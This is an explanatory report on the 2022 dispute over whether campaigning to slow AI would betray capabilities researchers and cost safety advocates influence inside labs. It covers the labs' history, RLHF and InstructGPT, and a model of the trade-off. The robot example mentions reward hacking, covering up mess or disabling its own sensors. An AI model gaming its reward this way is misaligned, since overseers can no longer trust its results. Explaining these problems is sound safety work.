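# Does calling for slower AI betray AI researchers? Safety advocates, capabilities staff and influence inside AI labs

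## Safety researchers, capabilities researchers and how they came to work together, to 2021

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, while AI capabilities researchers try to make those systems able to do more. People in the two groups are often friends, colleagues or former colleagues, and many from both work for the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in the field call these companies labs.

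In 2022, people who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe began arguing about slowdown advocacy, meaning any attempt to persuade labs, governments or the public that AI capabilities should advance more slowly, or only after developers have met certain safety conditions. Some held that such advocacy would betray the capabilities researchers who had become allies of the safety side, and that safety researchers would lose their influence inside labs. Others answered that asking for caution betrays nobody. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how the two groups became so close.

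### Two jobs that overlap

Capabilities researchers spend most of their week on experiments. They change a model's design, training data or training procedure, then run the new version and check whether it scores better at coding, mathematics or conversation.

A safety researcher's week can look much like a capabilities researcher's, but the aim is to find out whether a model will lie, help with a crime or exploit a loophole in its instructions, and to train it not to. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described one such project at OpenAI in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to judge a model's answers, wrote the instructions for judging, and dealt with edge cases in a shared chat room. Then they trained models of up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the results. The project came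 from OpenAI's alignment team (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend), and it also gave OpenAI a better product.

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared AI to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and Greenpeace went to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he also counted as the two biggest capabilities companies. People inside the labs can defend this arrangement because building aeroplanes and stopping them from crashing are complementary jobs. Many safety failures are also product failures. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is dangerous in some settings and annoying in nearly all of them, so fixing it improves both safety and capabilities.

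### What slowing AI could mean

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, used the phrase for three different things:

1. Less AI progress overall, as would happen if general funding for the field fell.
2. Effort moved from work that leads more directly to dangerous outcomes to other work. Broad concern about very large models, for example, might send people and money to other projects.
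3. Whole categories of work halted until researchers can be strongly confident that they are safe. For some systems the halt might be permanent, if they turned out to be intrinsically unsafe.

These would affect a capabilities researcher quite differently. A general fall in funding threatens the person's career. A shift of effort means a new project, perhaps in the same job. A conditional halt may stop only one line of the person's work, with a known way to restart it. A researcher could feel betrayed by a campaign for the general cut but welcome one for the conditional halt, so the phrase "slowing AI" is too broad to settle who has wronged whom.

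The methods proposed for slowing AI vary as much as the goals. Grace's examples include declining to work on AI, persuading labs to agree on when they would pause (temporarily stop some kind of training, testing or release), and limiting the supply of computing power. She suspected that many people had avoided the subject because talk of slowing AI made them think of sabotage or terrorism.

### Defection, and three claims that travel together

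In ordinary speech defection is a kind of betrayal. In game theory it is a type of move: a player defects by taking their own advantage when both sides would do better if both cooperated. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, and Grace described an arms race as a repeated version of it. Two players each choose whether to build weapons. Building costs one unit. A player who ends the round with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, which is ten units. The payoffs that follow from those rules are these, with Player 1's result first in each cell:

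| | Player 2 does not build | Player 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 does not build** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **Player 1 builds** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If Player 2 does not build, Player 1 gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If Player 2 builds, Player 1 loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. Player 1 does better by building in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for Player 2, so both build and end up at −1 when they could have stayed at 0. Building is defecting and holding back is cooperating. Repeating the game changes the calculation, because a player who defects in one round may find nobody willing to cooperate in the next.

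Among AI researchers, cooperation would presumably mean that capabilities researchers and their employers pay for safety teams, give them access to new models and listen to them, while safety researchers don't campaign against the labs' work. A safety researcher who took the access and campaigned anyway would be the defector. Whether the two groups ever had such an arrangement, and whether the payoffs have this structure, are still open questions.

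Grace's summary of the objection to slowdown advocacy contains three claims: people who agitate for slower progress are defecting against capabilities researchers, these researchers are good friends of the safety community, and their friendship helps ensure that labs take safety seriously.

The breach claim is that slowdown advocacy wrongs capabilities researchers by breaking a cooperative relationship. This moral claim depends on what the two sides had promised each other or could reasonably expect. The trust claim is that slowdown advocacy makes capabilities researchers and labs trust safety researchers less. In principle, one can check this by looking at what happened to access, hiring and goodwill after somebody campaigned for a slowdown. The influence claim is that good relations and safety-minded staff lead labs to make safer choices. Checking it requires finding actual decisions that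 labs would have made differently without those relations or staff.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A campaign might wrong nobody and still make enemies. Trust might be real without ever changing a release date, in which case losing it would do little harm to safety.

### How the labs grew out of worry about AI

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence (AI far more able than any human) and was an early proponent of AI safety. Hassabis has said that as superintelligence approached, the best thing might be to pause work on improving performance and analyse the systems in minute detail. Alexander, who gathered this history in Astral Codex Ten, guessed that DeepMind's founders hoped to collect the best researchers in one place under safety-conscious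 leaders, so that nobody would have to race. He labelled this speculation, and his account is second-hand, so it is better evidence of how safety advocates understood DeepMind than of what its founders intended.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, brought together AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence at a conference in Puerto Rico. The same effort produced an open letter on research priorities, with an attached research agenda, which about 8,600 people eventually signed. The letter was about how to reap the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls, so even researchers who worked only on making AI more capable could comfortably sign it, and many AI researchers did. The institute also began to fund safety research, including some of the early work of Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at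 Berkeley.

OpenAI followed at the end of 2015, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. It began as a non-profit whose mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely. In their public statement, the founders said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if people built or used it wrongly. But a lab founded out of worry about AI also competes with the existing labs, and Alexander thought OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind.

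The next step was to give the two groups a common research programme. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five problems that researchers could work on with the methods they already used. The authors came from Google Brain (Google's other AI laboratory at the time), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary cleaning robot:

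- It might knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean (side effects).
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- Its owners cannot check every decision about which stray objects to throw away, so it has to behave well on limited supervision (scalable oversight).
- It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never with a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
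- Strategies that it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" hardly discusses superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to needless speculation. They distinguished their approach from that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety organisation whose work they described as more philosophical. I infer from this framing that, in practice, people could now do safety research without holding any view about human extinction.

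The paper's acknowledgements suggest how small the circle was. They thank Legg at DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI for detailed feedback. They also thank Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, the philosopher Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, among others, for helpful discussions.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Nine months later Karnofsky's organisation became a partner of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) sets out the terms and reasoning for a grant of $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

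Open Philanthropy said openly that its $30 million grant to OpenAI was less about the money than the partnership, particularly the chance to play a role in how OpenAI approached safety. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also argued that close involvement would make safety work more legitimate and open up careers for people who wanted to do it. Open Philanthropy was making the influence claim five years before the quarrel. It also treated the claim as something to check, and the first of its follow-up questions was whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did.

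The page has a short section of relationship disclosures near the end. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The man who would help oversee OpenAI's safety work lived with two of its researchers and was about to marry into the family of one of them. Both researchers also advised Open Philanthropy, which was making the grant. These ties don't prove that friendship decided the grant. OpenAI had made the first approach, about funding for safety research, and the strategic argument could have persuaded someone with no personal connection. But Open Philanthropy said the existing "informal relationships" between the two staffs would help the partnership, so the ties were part of its stated case for the grant as well as a conflict of interest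 to disclose. Later critics would call this sort of closeness capture, meaning that people who are supposed to check an industry come to share its interests or outlook.

The terms on the page include no promise to keep quiet about the speed of AI development. This matters for the breach claim because the page describes the most formal tie with public terms between the two groups. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not be surprised by future disagreements with OpenAI's leaders, and that both organisations would probably publish more of their thinking as their views changed. Private understandings may have gone further.

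Such ties later became harder for outsiders to discover. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing these disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few where people had already discussed the relationships publicly or where the relationships mattered to the basic case for a grant. Its decision-makers still consider relationships before they approve a grant, and the organisation asks grant staff to declare family, romantic partners and close friends. The OpenAI page therefore documents one case well but doesn't show how typical that case was.

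In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had both left OpenAI, founded Anthropic with a group of former colleagues, including Chris Olah, the second author of *Concrete Problems*, and Jared Kaplan, whom the paper thanks for discussions. They presented the company as a more safety-conscious alternative to OpenAI. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of an early $580 million in funding came from rationalists and effective altruists, members of two overlapping movements in which worry about AI was common. Safety researchers who wanted something better than OpenAI had built another lab, and in 2022 Alexander used this pattern to explain why the safety movement was not fighting the AI companies.

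### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known technical product of these ties is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more. Somebody has to write the rule that determines the reward. This is easy for a game with a score, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for scrambling an egg, and a slightly wrong rule can lead the program to cheat, as in the cleaning robot example.

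Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people supply the missing rule by comparing examples. Three processes run at the same time. The program acts in its environment and adjusts itself to earn as much *predicted* reward as it can. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. A separate network, the reward predictor, adjusts its estimates to fit the person's choices so far, and the program trains on the updated estimates.

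The link between choices and rewards is a formula that resembles the rating system in chess. Write $R(A)$ for the total predicted reward over clip A. The predicted probability that the person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If the two totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is about 73%, and if A is ahead by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the predictor's rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

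The method needed surprisingly little feedback. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some Atari games, but on Qbert it failed to get past the first level with human feedback. People also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When they gave it all at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which made for very long rallies.

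Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and said their contribution was scaling it up to modern systems at a reasonable cost. Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg worked at its rival DeepMind, and they thanked both employers for encouraging the collaboration. They gave two reasons for the work, a few sentences apart. Removing the need for a hand-written reward would greatly expand the uses of reinforcement learning, and communicating people's real objectives to machines would be a step towards addressing worries about misaligned AI. A capabilities researcher could have joined for the first reason alone, and a safety researcher for the second.

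Language models were where both reasons paid off. Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team before leaving for the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, as Filan (2021) recounted when introducing him on a podcast. By then Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, and he was one of the leaders of the team that produced InstructGPT, a version of the company's GPT-3 model. Ouyang and colleagues gave the recipe:

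1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in all counting prompts from customers and from the contractors themselves, and GPT-3 trains to imitate the answers.
2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. This used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answers a further 31,000 or so prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to score highly with the reward model.

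In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike explained the difference this makes. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce text about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how text on a random webpage would continue. InstructGPT's answer was that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to Earth.

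On the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues tested, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the kinds of task their customers brought, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

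The safety team's result with InstructGPT was also excellent commercial news for OpenAI. In January 2022 the company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT was now the default for customers who paid to use its language models. OpenAI said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. The commercial appeal was deliberate. Ouyang and colleagues worried that labs might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", their term for the loss of performance that comes with making a model better behaved. Safety researchers who want labs to use their methods have good reason to make those methods commercially useful.

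InstructGPT was easier to steer, but that did not make it safe. It mostly did what users asked even when that could cause harm, and when its developers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes Christiano's 2023 description of RLHF as a "basic solution" meant to make it easier to work on harder alignment problems.

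Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Christiano and a critic argued under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* about whether the basic solution, RLHF, had also sped up the race. The critic thought that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as some $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that training on good sample dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that the public had not noticed how far language models had already come. Their views turned out to be closer than they had seemed once the critic explained that the $10 billion was a share of perhaps $200 to $500 billion in total AI investment. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed that releasing it had brought powerful AI 8 to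 16 weeks closer. These are informal estimates by two people who had been arguing about the question for years and had no way to measure the effect.

Christiano conceded that the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm concerned their involvement in training language models at all, with RLHF as a side issue. He and his critic also disagreed about John Schulman, a co-author of both *Concrete Problems* and the InstructGPT paper, whose team Christiano believed had built ChatGPT. The critic was fairly sure that Schulman cared about safety and would have dropped RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it was removing obstacles to commercial use. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have dropped it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

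## The 2022 argument that calling for slower AI would cost valuable friendships

Christiano and his critic were arguing about whether safety researchers had accidentally sped up AI. Months before ChatGPT came out, two pseudonymous writers on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, had asked why hardly anybody was trying to slow it down.

### The posts that broke the silence

"What an Actually Pessimistic Containment Strategy Looks Like", by a user called lc, compares AI to Iran's nuclear programme from Israel's point of view. Israel builds missile defences but doesn't rely on them. It also works to delay the programme by getting allies to impose sanctions, sabotaging facilities and trying to persuade Iranian nuclear scientists to defect. lc argues that an Israeli strategist would not be much swayed by the claim that Iran will get the bomb eventually, because every day without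 one is valuable.

Many LessWrong readers thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would be worse than an Iranian bomb, and some of them saw little hope of making it safe. lc expected those people to be trying to get top AI researchers to stop, and was surprised to learn that the idea was "quasi-taboo".

lc had in mind outreach and nonviolent resistance, and had tried some. EleutherAI, a non-profit collective, was releasing language models like those OpenAI kept private. lc joined its online chat, found that many members already shared the worries about AGI, and argued politely with a few of them for about an hour. By the end, some seemed to concede that publishing one of their technical results had been a mistake, and some admitted that their interest in publishing cool things, however dangerous, was perhaps unhealthy.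 Shortly afterwards, the group started using its models for alignment research, as it had already hinted it would. lc didn't know whether the conversation had helped in the long term.

This is one anecdote from the person who did the persuading, and EleutherAI might have done the same things anyway. But it is almost the only account in the 2022 debate of how capabilities researchers reacted when someone asked them to hold back, and they seem to have taken it well. One commenter warned lc not to expect the same at DeepMind or OpenAI, where most capabilities researchers did not share EleutherAI's beliefs about alignment and would react badly to being told that they were hastening everyone's death. lc agreed that each lab would need a different approach.

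The other post was *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, by a user writing under the name of the agronomist Norman Borlaug. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then expected AGI in about 13 years. As the post described it, the safety community's strategy was to rely entirely on getting a few alignment researchers into top labs and hope that they solved the alignment problem before their colleagues built AGI. This is the influence claim as described by a critic. The post proposed deliberate overregulation to gain time.

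A year later, the same writer called the post emotional and not very careful, and suggested a better policy would require new systems to pass safety benchmarks and to be reasonably interpretable, so that people can work out why a system behaves as it does. These requirements are close to the conditional halt on Grace's list and far from slowing everything. If enough people came to accept the danger, a shrinking cap on the computing power used in training could follow.

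Norman Borlaug also quoted at length from a Twitter thread by Kerry Vaughan, a former founder in the effective altruism movement. Vaughan argued that safety researchers will probably solve alignment if they have enough time, but that labs shorten that time because every paper they publish, every researcher they train and every product they sell makes it easier for other labs to build AGI. Even a lab that promises to hold back a dangerous system at the last moment has therefore shortened the time for everybody. According to Vaughan, a number of people in AI safety basically agreed but thought that Vaughan shouldn't say it, or at least that prominent effective altruists shouldn't.

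If Vaughan was right about these people, some of the silence was tactical, though it is hard to tell how deep it went. Under lc's post, one commenter who had discussed such strategies on and off for five years objected to the word "taboo", while another felt an inhibition that was hard to put into words, like being about to ask a stranger an inane question. Little had been written on the subject. Someone who asked on a forum what effective altruists thought about *Slowing down AI progress* had found only one recent blog post about it. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a follow-up to lc's post, listed four approaches with an outside chance of preventing disaster, the first being to persuade a significant part of the field to move from capabilities to safety.

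### Alexander's case for keeping the alliance

Scott Alexander linked to both LessWrong posts in "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", and wrote that the title question was the one he heard most often when he wrote about AI safety. He compared the situation to oil companies and Greenpeace going to the same parties, to show how puzzling it is that people who think AI could end the world would get excited about a friend's new capabilities project.

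He ruled out anything violent or illegal. The hostile acts he considered ranged from glaring a little at a friend who goes into capabilities research to lobbying for rules burdensome enough to hamstring the industry. He thought European rules had done this to genetically modified crops and American rules had done it to nuclear power.

Alexander described the capabilities companies and the alignment community as being in a sort of alliance, and asked whether to keep it or to turn on the companies when they least expected it. He thought the argument for betrayal was "pretty slim". He uses the language of the breach claim, but his reasons are nearly all about consequences. He mentions that the companies had been very nice to safety researchers, who might therefore owe them some gratitude, then turns to what safety researchers would lose by upsetting them. He doesn't point to any promise that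 a campaigner would be breaking. Apart from the word "betraying", his argument is a prediction that campaigning would damage trust, together with a belief that the trust was useful.

Many labs had safety teams, and Alexander thought these teams did good work and weren't just for show. He also thought the companies funded them well and gave them access to the newest models because the companies liked AI safety. If safety advocates began treating the companies as enemies, they might lose all this.

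The access was valuable in 2022. The InstructGPT project needed GPT-3, and few people outside a large company could get a model that size and retrain it. But InstructGPT also gives a reason to doubt that access depended only on goodwill. OpenAI's alignment team made its product better, which gave the company a reason to keep the team whatever campaigners wrote about it. Goodwill presumably matters more for safety work that earns nothing, such as looking for problems that might delay a release. A lab that feels attacked could cut that work without losing customers, so Alexander's fear seems reasonable for this part of safety research and less so for the rest.

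The AI safety movement needs recruits. In Alexander's account, most AI researchers outside the safety field were students, academics and people working on open-source projects, who felt neutral or mildly positive about safety. They also generally liked AI research. If the movement tried as hard as it could to prevent that research, they might come to see safety people the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life. Some would still join the movement, but recruiting them would be harder.

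This reason has nothing to do with the breach claim, because nobody can betray a graduate student they have no relationship with. It would hold even if the labs had never done safety researchers a favour. But it depends heavily on what the students think the campaign is for. Alexander was describing the reaction to a demand to prevent AI research, which threatens their careers in a way that a demand for tests before the largest training runs does not.

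A commenter under lc's post had argued for years, for a related reason, that safety advocates should win over the AI industry's own experts and not call for bans yet. The commenter compared AI to fossil fuels, which are hard to limit even though climate scientists are nearly unanimous. Limiting them would be far harder if climatology didn't exist and the only recognised experts on the long-term effects of burning oil were petroleum engineers, which the commenter thought was roughly the situation with AI.

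Alexander knew of a team that was trying to get everyone to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. If Hassabis ever slowed down near superintelligence, as he had talked of doing, other friendly companies might agree to join him. If regulation proved necessary, the companies could help draft it.

Alexander was open to slowing AI. He considered a coalition with trade unions, privacy advocates and conservatives who distrust technology, as well as limits on training data and government-backed safety standards. He was even willing to accept rules that let only three big companies research AGI, if they did it very slowly, though as a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea. But he opposed making enemies of companies whose agreement some of these plans would need. There was little evidence that the companies would agree. "Hearing them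 out" only means listening, and Hassabis had said that he *might* slow down, at some unknown date. A chance of future cooperation can be worth protecting, but in 2022 safety researchers could not point to much that it had delivered.

Another commenter on lc's post raised the same worry about governments. The commenter said some AI governance groups plan to become the experts whom officials call when something is clearly going wrong, because governments in a crisis will accept drastic measures, as they did with COVID lockdowns. The commenter suggested, without being sure, that officials might trust those experts less if they had spent the previous years stirring up grassroots campaigns.

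### Would shame slow the wrong labs?

Alexander also argued, separately from the point about friendship, that a campaign of shame like the climate movement's would do the most harm to the companies most responsive to it. In 2022 he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had safety as part of their culture and took the safety community's arguments seriously. If the campaign gave their leaders second thoughts, or led their employees to grumble and quit, these three companies would slow down. The companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would then take the lead, and they cared less about safety.

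Alexander asked whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048, using dates he said were made up. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-baked alignment methods existed by then, even if they took some extra time and money, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. If the choice was instead between 2030 and 2060, he added, thirty more years might produce an alignment technology so thorough that even sceptics would pay attention to it. The argument therefore depends on the length of the delay, which determines whether the extra years of research remove more risk than the worse developer adds.

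It also depends on how easily other people can replace the leaders. One critic of lc's post wrote that AI had an unlimited supply of researchers who could retrain, labs that would hire anyone who left DeepMind or OpenAI, and chips for their experiments. lc replied that very few people could do and publish important work towards AGI, and that the second-tier labs were already about ten times less effective than DeepMind for that reason. Neither offered data. If lc was right, slowing the leaders would slow nearly everybody, particularly if the companies behind them relied on the leaders' published research, as Vaughan's thread implied. If the critic was right, a successful campaign would mostly change which labs did the work.

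Grace tried out this sort of race in a spreadsheet. One of her examples sounds like a world in which a careful developer should hurry:

- Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- The careful developer's rival puts everything into capabilities and nothing into safety.
- The rival is somewhat more likely to make a mess of things even if its AI is safe.
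- If the careful developer moves from no safety work to full safety work, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero.
- Half the value of its safety work reaches the rival.

In Grace's model, the careful developer should still put everything into safety. It is then certain to lose the race, but the winner is halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace thought her models probably weren't very good and that the answer was sensitive to many inputs within plausible ranges.

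Her example weakens the idea that a careful lab must stay in front, but it differs somewhat from the situation that worried Alexander. Her developer slows down to do more safety research, while a lab that slows down because its staff have resigned in embarrassment may do less of it.

Regulation could have the same uneven effect as shame. When a user reposted Norman Borlaug's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters said that responsible companies are the most likely to comply with rules, and that the countries closest to AGI, which they took to be the United States and Britain, would be regulated first. They added that alignment research probably gets more productive as AGI approaches, so the leaders would lose the most useful months of their lead over the second-placed developer.

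One of these commenters then followed the thought a step further. If a lab that lets safety concerns slow it down falls behind and stops mattering, it is unclear how much difference safety-minded staff can make without regulation. This is awkward for Alexander. A lab that cannot afford to slow down because campaigners have shamed it can hardly afford to slow down because its own safety team asks nicely. The fiercer the race, the more a campaign against careful labs might backfire, and the less their friendship is worth. (Another user suspected a participant in this exchange of doing contract work for a major AI company. The participant declined to say, and advised readers to assume a conflict of interest.)

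The following year, *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) made a variation of this argument. It argued that people were criticising OpenAI too much because it had so many products, services and public statements to criticise, and that this probably made existential catastrophe more likely. In this version openness attracts the attack, whereas in Alexander's it was a capacity for shame. A lab that noticed the pattern might well say less in public, which would make all the labs harder to check.

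### Enemies, morons, weirdos and Luddites

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, was more pessimistic than Alexander. In a passage that Grace quotes, he predicted that any attempt to slow AGI research through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought the attempt would also be "massively counterproductive", since AI researchers would come to see safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

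The argument rests on two predictions, that a campaign for slower AI would fail to get a law passed and that it would anger AI researchers. If both are right, safety advocates would lose friendships and gain nothing. But one could be right without the other. A law might pass and leave researchers furious, in which case the anger might be worth it, or the law might fail without anyone holding a grudge.

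The top comment on lc's post, probably also by Byrnes since another commenter calls its writer Steve, describes how the damage might happen. Somebody tells a capabilities researcher off for hastening the apocalypse and gets told to go away. The researcher has now "heard the argument", thinks it is stupid, and will be quicker to dismiss a better version from a more careful advocate later. Steve made an exception for researchers who already accept the danger. He thought advocates could be more direct with them, and that this was probably why lc's conversation with EleutherAI had gone well. The comment is persuasive as a warning about manners and audience, but it does not show that researchers would react the same way to a polite case for testing models before release.

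Grace also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on the worry that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs. Yudkowsky's own public statements had raised the same worry. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of one of his Twitter threads, a commenter wrote that the thread was probably harmful to AI safety, because it mattered a great deal to the overall project whether OpenAI was cooperative or antagonistic.

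Grace mentioned both men to disagree with them. She thought that pushing for caution was cooperative, and that "we might get punished" described the fear more honestly than "we shouldn't defect". Nobody could test Byrnes's warning as a forecast about punishment until somebody ran a large public campaign, which happened in 2023.

### A shared hope for the future

A later reply to Alexander on LessWrong argued that his comparison had left out the main reason the two groups are so close. Both believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia, with things like abundant energy, long lives and perhaps space colonisation, and that AGI is the most useful tool for getting there. They disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align. Plenty of reasonable people outside the two groups reject all of these beliefs.

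Unlike oil companies, most environmentalists don't accept that fossil fuels will be an important part of the future. The reply compared AI safety researchers to environmentalists who want *cleaner* fossil fuels. Nobody would be very surprised to meet one of them at an oil industry party, or to learn that a former pipeline safety worker had founded a fracking company. It argued that AI had no equivalent of the campaigners for alternative energy. Their counterparts in AI would care about long-term progress but refuse to treat AGI as inevitable. For each goal, they would ask whether it was better to work on the problem directly than to build an AGI and ask it for the answer.

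This explains the parties better than Alexander does. If a common goal holds the friendships together, they may be tougher than he feared, because asking to reach that goal ten years later doesn't mean rejecting it. But ten years is a long time to someone who hopes AGI will let them live for centuries, a motive Grace also noticed among people worried about AI. A delay makes little difference to posterity, though it could mean that the present generation dies just before the utopia begins. A safety researcher who shares this motive may have reasons to avoid a slowdown that are unrelated to preserving influence inside labs.

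### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Nobody in the 2022 argument wrote down how much friendship they would trade for how much delay. The illustration below is this report's own and uses invented inputs.

Suppose good relations between safety researchers and labs cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, for example from 20% to 16%, and slowdown advocacy has a 30% chance of damaging those relations enough to halve the benefit. The expected harm from advocacy is then 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6 percentage points of added risk.

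Suppose also that a successful slowdown would cut the risk by 5 points. If advocacy raises the chance of a successful slowdown by 10 percentage points, it gains 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points, which is less than the 0.6 points it loses. To reduce risk overall, it has to raise that chance by more than 0.6 ÷ 5 = 12 percentage points, for example from 10% to above 22%.

In general, write $G$ for the risk that good relations remove, $p$ for the chance that advocacy sours them, $d$ for the share of the benefit that is then lost, and $S$ for the risk that a slowdown removes. Advocacy pays if it raises the chance of a slowdown by more than

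$$\frac{G \times p \times d}{S}$$

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. To be worthwhile, advocacy would have to raise the chance of a slowdown by more than the break-even figure, which is given in percentage points.

| Input (starting value) | Lower value | Break-even | Higher value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by good relations (4 points) | 1 point | 3 | 8 points | 24 |
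| Chance that advocacy sours relations (30%) | 10% | 4 | 60% | 24 |
| Share of the benefit lost if it does (half) | a tenth | 2.4 | all of it | 24 |
| Risk removed by a slowdown (5 points) | 2.5 points | 24 | 10 points | 6 |

None of these changes looks outlandish, and together they can produce almost any answer. If all four inputs are set to the values most favorable to advocacy, it needs to raise the chance of a slowdown by only 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. With the four least favorable values, it would need to raise that chance by 192 points, which is impossible.

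The 12-point threshold applies to a whole campaign. A single essay is much less likely to sour relations or bring about a slowdown. If its chance of souring relations is 0.3% instead of 30%, it has to raise the chance of a slowdown by only 0.12 points. People who argued in 2022 about whether "we" should campaign often didn't make clear whether they meant a whole campaign or a single essay.

The 2022 posts didn't measure any of the four inputs, or how much a campaign would raise the chance of a slowdown. Measuring the value of good relations would have required finding decisions that labs made differently because of safety-minded staff or friends. Alexander listed the teams, funding and access that safety researchers received, but he didn't try to trace whether these led to a safer release. The posts offered lc's hour with EleutherAI and Byrnes's opposing expectation on the chance and size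 of the damage, and Alexander's dates on the benefit of delay.

Alexander and Vaughan would have disagreed about whether that last input, the effect of a slowdown on risk, was positive or negative. Vaughan thought time mattered more than almost anything else, so a slowdown would greatly reduce risk. In Alexander's shame scenario, a slowdown affects only the careful labs and lets somebody worse take the lead, so it might increase risk. If so, a more successful campaign would do more harm, and the formula would be no help until campaigners found a kind of slowdown that also affected the companies that didn't care.

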